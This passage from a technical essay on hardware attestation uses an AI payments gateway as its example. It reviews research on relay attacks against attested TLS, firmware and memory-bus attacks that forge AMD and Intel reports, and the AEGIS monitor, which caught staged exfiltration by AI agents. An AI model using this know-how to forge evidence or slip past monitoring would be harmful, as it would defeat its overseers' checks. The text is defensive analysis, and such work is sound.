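where dᵢ is record i, || joins it to its index, and q is a large prime. If three records have hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and q is 97, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 8 in whatever order the software reads them. Replacing the last record with one whose hash is 6 would give 90. The index is there because a host could otherwise return record 7 when the software asked for record 2, and the product would be the same at the end.

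For weights, the overhead is mostly a fixed delay. Hashing the 15 GB Llama-3.1-8B model took about 27 seconds. With a proof, a run with a single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15, while a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, or 13 percent longer. The overhead is larger when reading a dataset from disk, because hashing each record takes about 2.4 milliseconds. This added 6 percent to the time for training a small model, but 74 percent to the time for computing simple statistics on the same text collection. The paper's abstract gives an overhead below 11 percent for common operations, calculated as a share of the longer run, but a few of the paper's results are slightly higher even by that measure.

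Chantasantitam and colleagues trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing and power use). They used an automated prover to show that a dishonest host couldn't forge or replay the evidence, but they modeled the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit.

### Changes after the measurement

Suppose the gateway has a memory bug that lets an attacker take control of it with a specially made invoice while it is running. The attacker's code then runs inside the encrypted virtual machine, protected by the same isolation that keeps the provider out. The launch measurement doesn't reveal this, because it was taken from the code that loaded in March.

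Attesting again doesn't help, because an attacker with full control of the virtual machine can request a new report and put his own public key in its free field. The processor will sign it, and the measurements will match. Hashing each new program before it runs, as EnclaveX does, detects an added program but not the corruption of one that is already running.

Control-flow attestation is meant to detect this by recording the path a program takes. Before deployment, the verifier builds a graph of the program in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a permitted jump between blocks. At run time, a monitor reports the blocks the program visits, and the verifier looks for any jump that isn't in the graph. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended this method from CPUs to GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once in groups of 32 that usually execute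 the same instruction, so WarpGuard makes one record per group.

WarpGuard also records each point where the processor hands work to the GPU. In the paper's example, a robot's program chooses among several models based on the robot's location. An attacker can swap the obstacle detector for another approved model that nearly always finds no obstacle, without changing any files. To catch this, the verifier needs a list of which GPU programs may start at each point and with what settings.

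The researchers reproduced a published attack on a small embedded NVIDIA computer. An oversized input overwrote a return address, and the GPU jumped into a function it should never have called. The program's code hadn't changed, so a hash taken at loading would still have matched. WarpGuard's verifier caught the jump immediately.

The rest of the prototype is less complete. It collects the processor's trace without checking it, and it lists GPU launches for a person to inspect. The researchers argue that the design would catch swapped or altered GPU programs, but they didn't test this. The prototype identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that does little to stop someone from deliberately constructing a match, so a real deployment would need a cryptographic hash.

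The main obstacle to using WarpGuard is speed. Across eight image-processing models, block-by-block tracing made the system between 15.5 and 120 times slower. Tracing only at the function level reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times but recorded less detail. Most of the delay comes from the software that inserts the recording code, and NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available tracing hardware that could replace it. WarpGuard also trusts the operating system, the GPU drivers and the monitor, which in the prototype runs in the same process as the monitored program. It therefore has to run on an attested machine and can't replace that attestation.

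Control-flow attestation wouldn't detect that a planted email has misled an agent, because every program still follows its control-flow graph. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, which instead checks what agents do on shared scientific computing clusters. Each agent has a profile of the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may move. A probe in the operating system's kernel records the agent's system calls, and once a second a program on the machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and can have the cluster slow, suspend or kill the job.

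AEGIS detected all four staged attacks in each of three trials. In one attack, an agent left data in a shared folder for a second agent to send out. The median delay was about half a second because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. The verifier used about 0.04 percent of the processor's time. In tests that only read files, the probe made reading 28 percent slower, though ordinary jobs should slow down much less. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions. These are small tests that the system's designers wrote, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

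The half-second delay would be a serious problem for payments. In the trials, between 50 and 519 bytes left the cluster before detection, which is enough to leak a secret key, since many are only 32 bytes long. At least for irreversible actions, a gateway that refuses a call beforehand gives a stronger guarantee than a monitor that detects it afterwards. AEGIS also assumes that the attacker never gains administrator access to the cluster. Li and colleagues name the constraint profile as the main limitation, because an action counts as a violation only if the profile forbids it. The payments company's policy file has the same limitation.

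### Reports relayed from another machine

The evidence can also be accurate but describe the wrong machine. The payments company's key service might connect to the gateway over TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, each side sends a public value and combines the other side's public value with its own private one. This gives both sides the same secret, which they use to derive their encryption keys. Attested TLS adds a hardware report that identifies the software at the other end to the client. It is hard to show that the machine described in the report is the one that holds the connection's keys.

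*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which presents an early design for Intel's processors, already warned that without such a link a compromised endpoint could claim a third machine's properties.

Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, outlines the simplest attack in slides for an IETF meeting. If only the nonce links the report to the connection, an impostor can forward the genuine gateway's report as its own. The payments gateway prevents this by putting a hash of its public key in the report.

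The hash helps only if no one outside the gateway has the private key. A bug might leak the key, or someone might have generated it elsewhere and supplied it at start-up. Anyone with a copy can then open their own connection and present the gateway's report.

The IETF draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ways of linking a report to a connection during the handshake. It summarises a paper by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet for the ESORICS 2026 security conference. The researchers modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while treating its cryptography as unbreakable. Three of the methods use an early exporter, a value that both sides can calculate before the handshake ends.

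| Value in the report | Systems that use it, according to the draft |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI service |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
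| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier IETF draft |

All seven were vulnerable to relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues suspect that no method that attests only during the handshake can fully work. The keys that encrypt the client's actual data depend on a record of the handshake, and that record includes the report, so the gateway has to produce the report before those keys exist.

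The work led to a public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, for Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. The attestation report is tied to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so an attacker who extracts the key can relay or divert the session. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as keeping firmware up to date, but no complete workaround.

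Other suppliers have since accepted the finding. Cocos AI's technical response, *TLS and TEEs*, lists the company's own product as vulnerable, along with Meta's Private Processing, Contrast and the consortium's project. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July 2026. A week earlier, the consortium's project had closed its code repository, and the earlier IETF draft had been withdrawn by its authors. Sardar and colleagues' timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta.

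How serious the relay attack is depends mainly on how an attacker would get the key. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but also rates it as highly complex and as needing local access. If the attacker must first extract a private key from a protected virtual machine, the relay is arguably a secondary problem for the older designs, because the extraction has already defeated much of the protection. That argument doesn't apply to keys that came from outside the machine, or to designs that rely on a nonce alone, where the attacker needs no stolen key.

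Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS "one of the weakest links in the ecosystem" because it scores higher than several hardware flaws. This is weak evidence, since their comparison includes two physical hardware attacks that never received a score.

Their remedy is to attest after the handshake, when both sides can calculate an exporter value from that connection's secrets. The gateway can put a hash of this value in its report, and the key service can compare it with a hash of its own value. An attacker in the middle has one connection to each side, with different secrets, so the hashes won't match. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a separate proposal, also says that attestation after the handshake should prevent relays.

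The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS, and its participants haven't settled the question. One current draft keeps attestation in the handshake, links the report to the connection in a new way, and adds later rounds that check the machine again. Sardar and colleagues object that the new link still involves no shared secret. They argue that if the later rounds are what stops the relay, the handshake step only adds complexity.

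*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a different way to link a report to a connection. Its system, TLSLatch, adds to the report a hash of the public value that the server sent in the current handshake, and the client checks this against the value it received. Only the holder of the matching private value can derive the connection's keys, so the design depends on the approved kernel and TLS software keeping that private value inside the virtual machine. An attacker who stole only the server's signing key would gain nothing from it.

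### Whose machine it is, and where

A report can be correctly tied to a connection that leads to the wrong server. Websites prove their identity with a certificate issued for their name. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, point out that two attested TLS designs replace this certificate with the hardware report. The report shows that the client has reached a genuine chip running the right software, but not whose chip it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server that runs the same software.

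For the payments company, this could mean machine B, with its million-euro ceiling, or a computer in the attacker's own building, where he can open the case. Checking an ordinary certificate as well as the report makes diversion harder. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the machine also prove which organisation owns it. The company then has to trust that organisation to keep attackers away from the hardware.

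Proving where a machine is requires evidence from outside it, because the usual reports contain nothing about location. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a preprint, used the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of it, or 200,000 km a second. If a landmark at a known position gets a reply after a time t, the machine can't be farther away than

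r = ½ × t × 200,000 km/s

A reply after 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is within 79 km of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

They tried this on a rented NVIDIA B200, using 169 volunteer-hosted measurement devices around the world. They discarded one device that reported an impossibly short time, probably because it was registered at the wrong place. The others put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. Precision depends on having measurement devices nearby. For an older V100 GPU in an area with fewer of them, the figure was 270 km. A coarser test, on a machine said to be in Sofia, ruled out New York but not Reykjavik.

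The host can delay its replies but can't make them arrive faster than light allows, so a quick reply shows that something is close to the landmark. This matters for proposals to require proof that export-controlled AI chips are in approved countries. Timing can support such a claim, but slow replies can't establish that a chip is outside a forbidden country, because the host may have delayed them.

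Relays are a problem here too, since a computer in the approved city could answer on behalf of a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose fingerprinting the GPU itself. Small differences in how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory form a pattern, which stayed almost unchanged through six hours at full load. They distinguished two chips with 100 percent accuracy, but the chips were different products. They rely on earlier research for evidence that chips of the same model can be told apart.

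The fingerprint also doesn't seem to stop the relay. For the B200, the landmarks timed replies from an open network port, while the fingerprint came from a separate program running on the GPU. A computer in the right city could answer the landmarks itself and forward that program to the genuine GPU in another country. Ruling this out would require the quick reply to come from the GPU or from a chip known to be attached to it.

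## How compromised machines have produced valid reports

A verifier can reach the right machine and still get a false report. In 2025 and 2026, researchers made genuine AMD and Intel servers sign false reports. Such a report could pass all five of the verifier's checks, and the key service would then release the payments company's bank credential to software the company had never seen. As far as anyone knows, the flaws behind these attacks were mistakes or engineering compromises rather than deliberate, hidden changes to a chip.

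### A missing check in AMD's firmware

AMD's design requires customers to trust the processor's circuits, its microcode and the firmware of the security processor that signs the reports. It leaves the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware outside this trusted computing base because the cloud provider can replace both. This works only if the security processor checks what the motherboard firmware has set up. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that it didn't check enough.

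An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which carries each memory request either to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The motherboard firmware writes some of the routing rules, since the board's maker knows which devices are attached. The firmware should then lock the rules, but the security processor never checked that it had. The network also applied the rules for devices to the security processor's own requests, even when it was writing to main memory. Malicious motherboard firmware could therefore stop the security processor's writes from reaching main memory.

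The important writes set up the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory and stops the hypervisor from changing a guest's pages. Without them, the security processor still reported a successful start, but the hypervisor controlled the table. The researchers then booted an altered virtual machine and replaced its stored launch measurement with one from an approved image. The security processor signed a report containing the approved measurement, and the attack worked every time.

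In the payments case, the altered image could be a gateway with no payment limit. The failed assumption was that the hardware and firmware fill in the report accurately. The signing firmware was genuine and unmodified, but it signed a measurement that someone had changed in memory.

Fabricked requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but no physical access or special equipment. A cloud provider already has that control, though an outsider would find it hard to get. The researchers tested one processor from AMD's fifth server generation. They didn't try the attack on rented cloud machines, partly because bad firmware might have disabled them permanently. AMD's advisory for the flaw (CVE-2025-54510), *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, also lists updates for the third and fourth generations, so the flaw probably affected more than the generation tested.

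Schlüter and colleagues couldn't examine Intel's equivalent checks because Intel doesn't document them. They cite a Google review of TDX that considered malicious motherboard firmware and found no weakness, though the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code. The review provides some reassurance about Intel, but less than if outsiders could study the design.

### More flaws of the same kind

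Fixing that check didn't end the problem. XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page on a website that collects attacks on the network inside AMD processors, describes another way to corrupt the routing. The attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device they control, and the start-up checks pass even though nothing has initialised the memory protections. As with Fabricked, the hypervisor can then read and change a guest's memory or forge valid reports.

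*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the disclosure of Mior, which needs the same access as Fabricked. The researchers demonstrated Mior in laboratory tests. AMD lists new firmware for the security processor dated 12 August, but The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December.

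Two more attacks belong to this family. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) concerns caches, the small, fast memories in which processor cores keep recent data. A hypervisor could change a setting so that the security processor ignored the caches and used out-of-date contents from main memory. Schlüter and Shinde report that this gave them full read and write access to a confidential virtual machine on fourth- and fifth-generation processors, with a 100 percent success rate. The other attack, BreakFAST, diverts the security processor's requests into a separate control network. XCA notes that AMD has assigned BreakFAST two vulnerability numbers.

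AMD accepts that Staleus is a real flaw but describes it more mildly than the researchers do. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* mentions lost updates and possible data corruption, and says a practical attack would need precise timing. The researchers are more convincing on this point because they built an attack that worked reliably.

These four attacks have different causes, but in each one the security processor relies on a part of the chip that untrusted software can configure. To prevent all attacks of this kind, AMD would have to find every such setting and lock or check it, and customers can't tell how many remain unprotected.

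### Attacks that follow a truthful report

An attack can make a report useless after the processor has signed it, even if the report was accurate at the time. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on AMD processors. The attack depends on hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. Each stream has a stack pointer, which holds the address of the program's current working data, including where to continue when a function ends.

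Researchers found an undocumented setting that let a hypervisor on one half of a core shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine on the other half. The shift makes the virtual machine read the wrong data or continue at the wrong point in its code, and the hypervisor doesn't have to decrypt the virtual machine's memory to cause this.

In four demonstrations, the researchers recovered a private key, logged in without the password and gained full control of the virtual machine in two ways. According to The Hacker News, one faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key. The attacks do not change the launch measurement. The failed assumption was that the reported firmware version isolates the virtual machine properly.

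StackWarp requires administrator access to the host but no physical access. The researchers say it affects five generations of AMD's Zen design, although only the last three support the kind of confidential virtual machine discussed here. AMD rated the flaw (CVE-2025-29943) as medium severity (4.6 out of 10). Such scores are lower when an attacker needs administrator rights, which makes sense for most software, but a confidential virtual machine is supposed to stay secure even against the host's administrator.

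AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025. According to Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the updates came with higher security version numbers, so a verifier can refuse machines that don't have them. Zhang also advises operators to consider turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines with particularly high integrity requirements. A payments gateway would qualify, and it does so little computing that the lost speed would hardly matter.

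The Fabricked attack can also be carried out after a truthful report. AMD's debug mode lets the hypervisor have a guest's memory decrypted, and a report shows whether the mode is on. Schlüter and colleagues switched it on after the guest had been attested. The setting was encrypted, so each attempt had only a 50 percent chance of success. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the guest couldn't detect the failed attempts.

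Some attacks leak data without forging reports or changing the gateway's rules. *SKYFALL* presents one in which privileged software recovers fragments of a confidential virtual machine's data from the processor's cache. Those fragments could include the bank credential.

### A signing key read from the memory bus

Someone who can open the server has more options. The processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and the traffic between them crosses a set of wires called the memory bus. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise TEE.fail, an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module and recorded the traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, and they built it from second-hand equipment with tweezers and a soldering iron.

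Everything on the bus is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one location in the gateway's memory only ever holds "approve" or "refuse", which appear on the bus as 7F and C2. Somebody who sees 7F during a payment known to have been approved can recognise every later approval without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues used such patterns to work out a secret key while Intel's own software was signing with it.

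The researchers extracted the key of the Intel enclave that certifies the quoting enclave. They took it from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to fully patched machines. With that key, they could certify their own signing keys and produce a report for any program on any computer, without protected hardware. Attestation depends on nobody having copied a key out of a genuine device, and that was no longer true. A verifier that only checks the report can't detect the forgery, because the signatures do lead back to Intel.

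TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation, without breaking a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications without any hardware protection, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that confidential virtual machines are the trust anchor for NVIDIA's system. Putting the GPU report's nonce in the processor's report doesn't help, because someone who can forge the processor's report can include any GPU's nonce. A dishonest provider could therefore run the company's invoice checker on an unprotected card.

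Better protection for Intel's keys wouldn't solve the whole problem. The researchers also took a private key directly from an application enclave belonging to Secret Network, a privacy-focused blockchain, and used it to obtain the network's master key. On AMD's fifth-generation processors, they recovered signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running in a confidential virtual machine. A recent AMD feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it didn't prevent the attack because it doesn't hide the encrypted data on the wires between the processor and memory. The Hacker News (2025) describes TEE.fail as the first demonstrated attack of its type on DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

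Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how current processors encrypt memory, so these processors will always have the weakness.

### Old data that still decrypts

The TEE.fail board only observes memory traffic. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built one that makes selected writes to memory disappear. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, but the memory module keeps its old contents. The parts cost $159 per board in a batch of ten, not counting assembly or research. An attacker can install the board in minutes and then do everything else through software. The board runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 boards had to slow the bus down, which made them easier to notice.

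DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, the guarantee that reading an address returns the last value written there. As a simplified example, suppose the gateway has a daily limit of 1,000 euros and stores the day's total, initially 0, in encrypted memory. After a payment of 900 euros, the gateway writes 900, but the board drops the write. When the gateway next reads that address from memory, it gets the old ciphertext, which decrypts without error to 0, and it approves another 900 euros. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this because the attacker doesn't need to read the total or change any ciphertext.

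Intel's earlier protection for PCs guarded against the replay of old memory contents, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up replay protection to support as much as 1 TB on servers. The larger capacity lets the payments company put an ordinary virtual machine inside the protected region, but leaves that machine without protection against replay.

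On Intel's TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to corrupt the tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. This let the attacker's virtual machine reach any address in the server. What it could do there depends on which of TDX's two memory-integrity modes the server uses. The default is logical integrity. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, also detects tampering by a virtual machine that uses a different encryption key.

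| Platform | Attack on another customer's virtual machine | False measurement for the attacker's own virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| TDX, logical integrity | Yes, including switching on debug mode to read its memory | Yes |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | No | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Some interference, with more limited effects | Not reported |

The debug attack resembles the one in Fabricked. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and the attacker can restore the original setting afterwards, so the victim's attestation status doesn't change.

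The forged measurement is more dangerous for the payments company because the stronger mode doesn't prevent it. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software he likes and overwrites its launch measurement with that of the approved gateway. His own virtual machine's key protects the record, so cryptographic integrity checks don't detect the change. Intel's module then signs the false measurement. The verifier can't detect the forgery, so the key service sends the credential to the attacker's virtual machine.

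The results for AMD are weaker. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with AMD's confidential virtual machines, but they claim to forge evidence only for TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the impact on AMD as more limited, and reports that no simple software patch is possible for any affected product.

### The dispute over physical access

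AMD doesn't intend to fix TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same of another attack that needs access to the motherboard. According to SC Media, Intel and AMD both said that DDRop falls outside their threat models.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. A technician or contractor with access to the racks could install the board, someone could plant it while the server is in transit, or a government could order the provider to allow access. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain services, many of which let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. The person running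 such a machine may be the one the report is supposed to guard against, and can open the case at any time.

The makers' account of what they promised is well supported, since AMD's technical paper dates from 2020. But a customer who is told only that the cloud provider can't see inside the machine has been told more than the makers will defend. The Unmitigated Risk post and the Confidential Computing Consortium disagree about the cloud provider, and TEE.fail and DDRop support the post. If the firmware is sound, a report can be good evidence that an attacker with only software access hasn't compromised the machine, but it can't show that nobody has tampered with the memory bus.

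The falling price also changes who can carry out a physical attack. At $170,000, it was a project for a well-funded laboratory, but a single employee could pay $159, and the payments gateway might authorise far more than that in one transaction. The remaining obstacles in a large, guarded data centre are locks, cameras and the risk of losing a job, none of which exist in the attacker's own home. A customer therefore needs to know where the machine is and who controls the room. The customer also has to decide how far to trust the operator to guard that room, because the chip makers can't decide that for them.

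Since the disclosure of TEE.fail, some blockchain projects have begun to check that machines are in known data centres, or to accept only specific processors they know to be in secure locations.

### Recovery after a flaw

When a flaw becomes public, the company needs to tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. It can't rely on the provider to install every update, since the provider may be the attacker. It has to raise the minimum version that its verifier accepts. AMD's advisory for Fabricked gives these minimums for the security processor's SNP firmware:

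| AMD server processors | Minimum version | Update released |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, plus a mitigation flag | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

A company that still accepts version 4 on an EPYC 9005 gets no benefit from the patch, because a dishonest provider can keep running the old firmware.

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to hear of such flaws before their customers so that they can install the patches, even though the providers are the potential attackers. For over four months after the first update, a provider could have known more about the weakness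 than the customers it affected.

Raising the minimum accepted firmware version works only if an attacker can't forge the version in a machine's report. In AMD's first confidential virtual machines, the version was a field in the report, and each chip used one permanent signing key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known vulnerability, extract the key and sign reports that listed the newest version.

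SEV-SNP was supposed to fix this by giving each version a different key. Shen and Qin explain how it works. Every chip contains a secret root seed, and code in read-only memory hashes it repeatedly before passing the result to the firmware. In simplified form,

seed(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(root)

where v is the firmware's security version, from 0 to 255, and the exponent is the number of times the code applies the hash function H. Version 5 receives the root seed after 250 hashes and version 4 after 251. Firmware at version 5 can apply H once more to get the seed for version 4, but going from 4 to 5 would mean reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. A hole in version 4 therefore exposes the keys for version 4 and below, and the verifier can refuse them all. The chip repeats the process for each layer of firmware and for the microcode.

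Companies can recover from Fabricked by patching because the attack falsifies the measurement but doesn't extract the signing key. An unpatched machine therefore still signs with a key that reveals its old version.

Shen and Qin broke the scheme on the EPYC 7003 series, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed using software alone, with full control of the host and the ability to replace its stored firmware. AMD had protected the circuits that store the seed against reading but not properly against writing, which was enough to reveal it. Someone with the seed can calculate the key for every version, so the chip can report version 29, or any later one the company chooses to require, while running firmware from years ago. The first step of the attack also relies on a flaw in the chip's read-only memory, which AMD can't change after manufacture.

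AMD replied, in a statement that Shen and Qin reprint, that no action is necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but AMD's 2021 remedy didn't stop the vulnerable firmware from running. The remedy relied on the version-specific keys to expose any machine running that firmware, and an attacker with the root seed can get around those keys. A cautious company should probably stop accepting reports from the EPYC 7003 series for anything as valuable as a bank credential.

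For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the seed's storage. They also suggest including a hash of the firmware in the key, so that altered firmware would get a different key whatever version it claimed. The drawback is that AMD could no longer issue several firmware releases under one security version, or let newer firmware produce reports for an older version.

When a key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and the first of the verifier's five checks will then reject every report signed with that key. But the manufacturer has to know which key leaked. A thief has good reason to hide the theft, and his forged reports look the same as genuine ones. The manufacturer could instead revoke the keys of every chip with the flaw. For TEE.fail, verifiers would then reject reports from honest customers of nearly every current server product, and those customers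 would have no repaired model to move to.

A list of approved processors is more practical. If the company accepts reports only from chips it knows are in its provider's data centre, a key stolen from a machine elsewhere can't be used against it. The list doesn't protect against a thief who works in that data centre. If an impostor has already received the bank credential, the company has to cancel it at the bank and check every payment made since the last report it still has reason to believe.

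## Which suppliers must be trusted, and for what

The missing check in AMD's firmware and the key that researchers took from an Intel server both led to false reports, but the underlying problems were different. AMD had made a mistake, whereas an Intel-certified key had ended up in the wrong hands. Trusting a supplier means believing several separate things about it, and four of them matter for a hardware report:

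- Honesty. The supplier hasn't deliberately built in a harmful function and doesn't lie about what its product does.
- Competence. The product works as the supplier intends.
- Key custody. Nobody else can use the keys behind the supplier's signatures.
- Freedom from compulsion. No government can force the supplier to act against its customers.

A supplier can meet one of these conditions and fail another. AMD's firmware was unsafe in the case of Fabricked, but nothing suggests that AMD was dishonest, lost a key or acted under orders. An honest and capable cloud provider with well-guarded keys can still receive a court order to hand over a customer's data. TEE.fail was a failure of custody because the attackers stole a key from a chip in their possession. As far as anyone knows, Intel's own root key stayed safe.

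These risks also call for different precautions. Outside reviewers can find mistakes, but they can't protect a supplier from a court order. Revoking a certificate helps when a key is stolen but not when the supplier is dishonest, because the supplier usually decides what to revoke. The risk of compulsion depends mainly on which governments have power over the supplier, however good its engineering is.

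### The parties behind the gateway

The chip designer designs most of the processor that runs the payments gateway, and may buy ready-made circuit blocks, such as a memory interface, from a licensed-design vendor. A foundry makes the silicon, and a packager mounts the pieces on a base and wires them together. A board maker puts the chip on a motherboard and supplies the board's firmware. Other parties sign the processor's firmware, certify its keys, run the server and check its reports.

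| Party | What it could do if it failed | Would a report show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Leave a flaw or a hidden function in the circuits | No |
| Licensed-design vendor | The same, inside the block it sells | No |
| Foundry | Alter the circuits during manufacture | No |
| Packager | Add a component, or tap the wiring inside the package | No |
| Board maker | Ship firmware that misconfigures the processor, or a board that taps the memory bus | Usually not |
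| Firmware signer | Sign firmware that weakens isolation or falsifies reports | Sometimes: Intel's TDX reports include a hash of the module, while AMD's give only a version number |
| Key issuer | Certify a key that isn't in a genuine chip | No |
| Cloud operator | Load different software, or attack the machine physically | Yes for measured software, no for physical attacks |
| Verification service | Approve a bad report | No, unless the company also checks the original report |

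A report gives little protection against most of these parties because their work lies beneath the attestation floor or they control a key that makes false reports valid. It is most useful against the cloud operator, but only for software. Even for entries marked "sometimes", the company normally depends on the supplier for the expected hash.

The table's nine rows may involve fewer than nine companies. AMD designs its processors, signs their firmware and issues their keys, so a single court order or break-in at AMD could affect three rows.

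The number of parties a customer must trust also depends on whether the product works as designed. AMD's design was meant to remove the need to trust board makers, but until AMD fixed the Fabricked vulnerability, customers were trusting them without knowing it.

### Whose key signs the report

The certificate chain behind a report ends at a root key. For Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the product on which Jin and colleagues ran their guardrail, that key belongs to Amazon's certificate authority. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* names the Nitro Hypervisor, Amazon's own software, as the root of trust. The report contains a hash of the enclave's image, so the payments company could check that the image matched the approved gateway. But Amazon could also sign such a report for a gateway that had never run in an enclave, and no chip maker could detect this.

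AWS also tells customers to turn off revocation checking when they validate these certificates. If a signing key leaked, customers would have to rely on the certificates' expiry dates and on Amazon's response.

Amazon also rents out AMD confidential virtual machines, whose attestation reports trace back to AMD. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* describes two kinds of signing key. On a Dedicated Host, a physical server reserved for one customer, the processor signs with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is unique to that chip. On a shared server, it signs with a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD issues for AWS. A presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, lists AMD and the cloud provider together as the endorser of a VLEK.

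Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain that AMD's key service keeps a separate VLEK seed for each enrolled cloud provider, which lets customers' work move among that provider's servers. For the payments company, the advantage is that a VLEK signature ties the report to AWS, so an impostor couldn't use a VCEK stolen from a server in somebody's home. But the signature doesn't identify a particular chip, which makes it harder to enforce a list of approved processors. The company also has to trust AMD to guard the seed on AMD's own servers.

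A company that wants the chip-specific key can rent a Dedicated Host in any of Amazon's commercial regions. AWS offers the shared version only in Ohio and Ireland and adds 10 percent to the hourly price, according to its *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*. Both versions use the same families of machines. As of November 2026, AWS's instructions list only one supported processor model, Milan, which is AMD's name for the EPYC 7003 series. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from that series. A company that refuses reports from it therefore can't use AMD's confidential virtual machines on AWS.

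### Provider software between the customer and the chip

A report can carry AMD's signature without covering the gateway. Eisoldt and colleagues found that on AWS, the AMD processor's launch measurement includes only the virtual firmware. Amazon publishes the source code of this firmware, so customers can rebuild it and check the hash. But the gateway is in the operating system image, which the measurement leaves out. An Amazon tool also modifies that image before launch, and customers can't export the modified image.

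Amazon offers a virtual TPM, NitroTPM, that can measure the operating system. But it runs outside the confidential virtual machine, and AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* shows that Amazon's certificate authority signs its reports too. The company would have AMD's signature for the firmware and Amazon's for the gateway.

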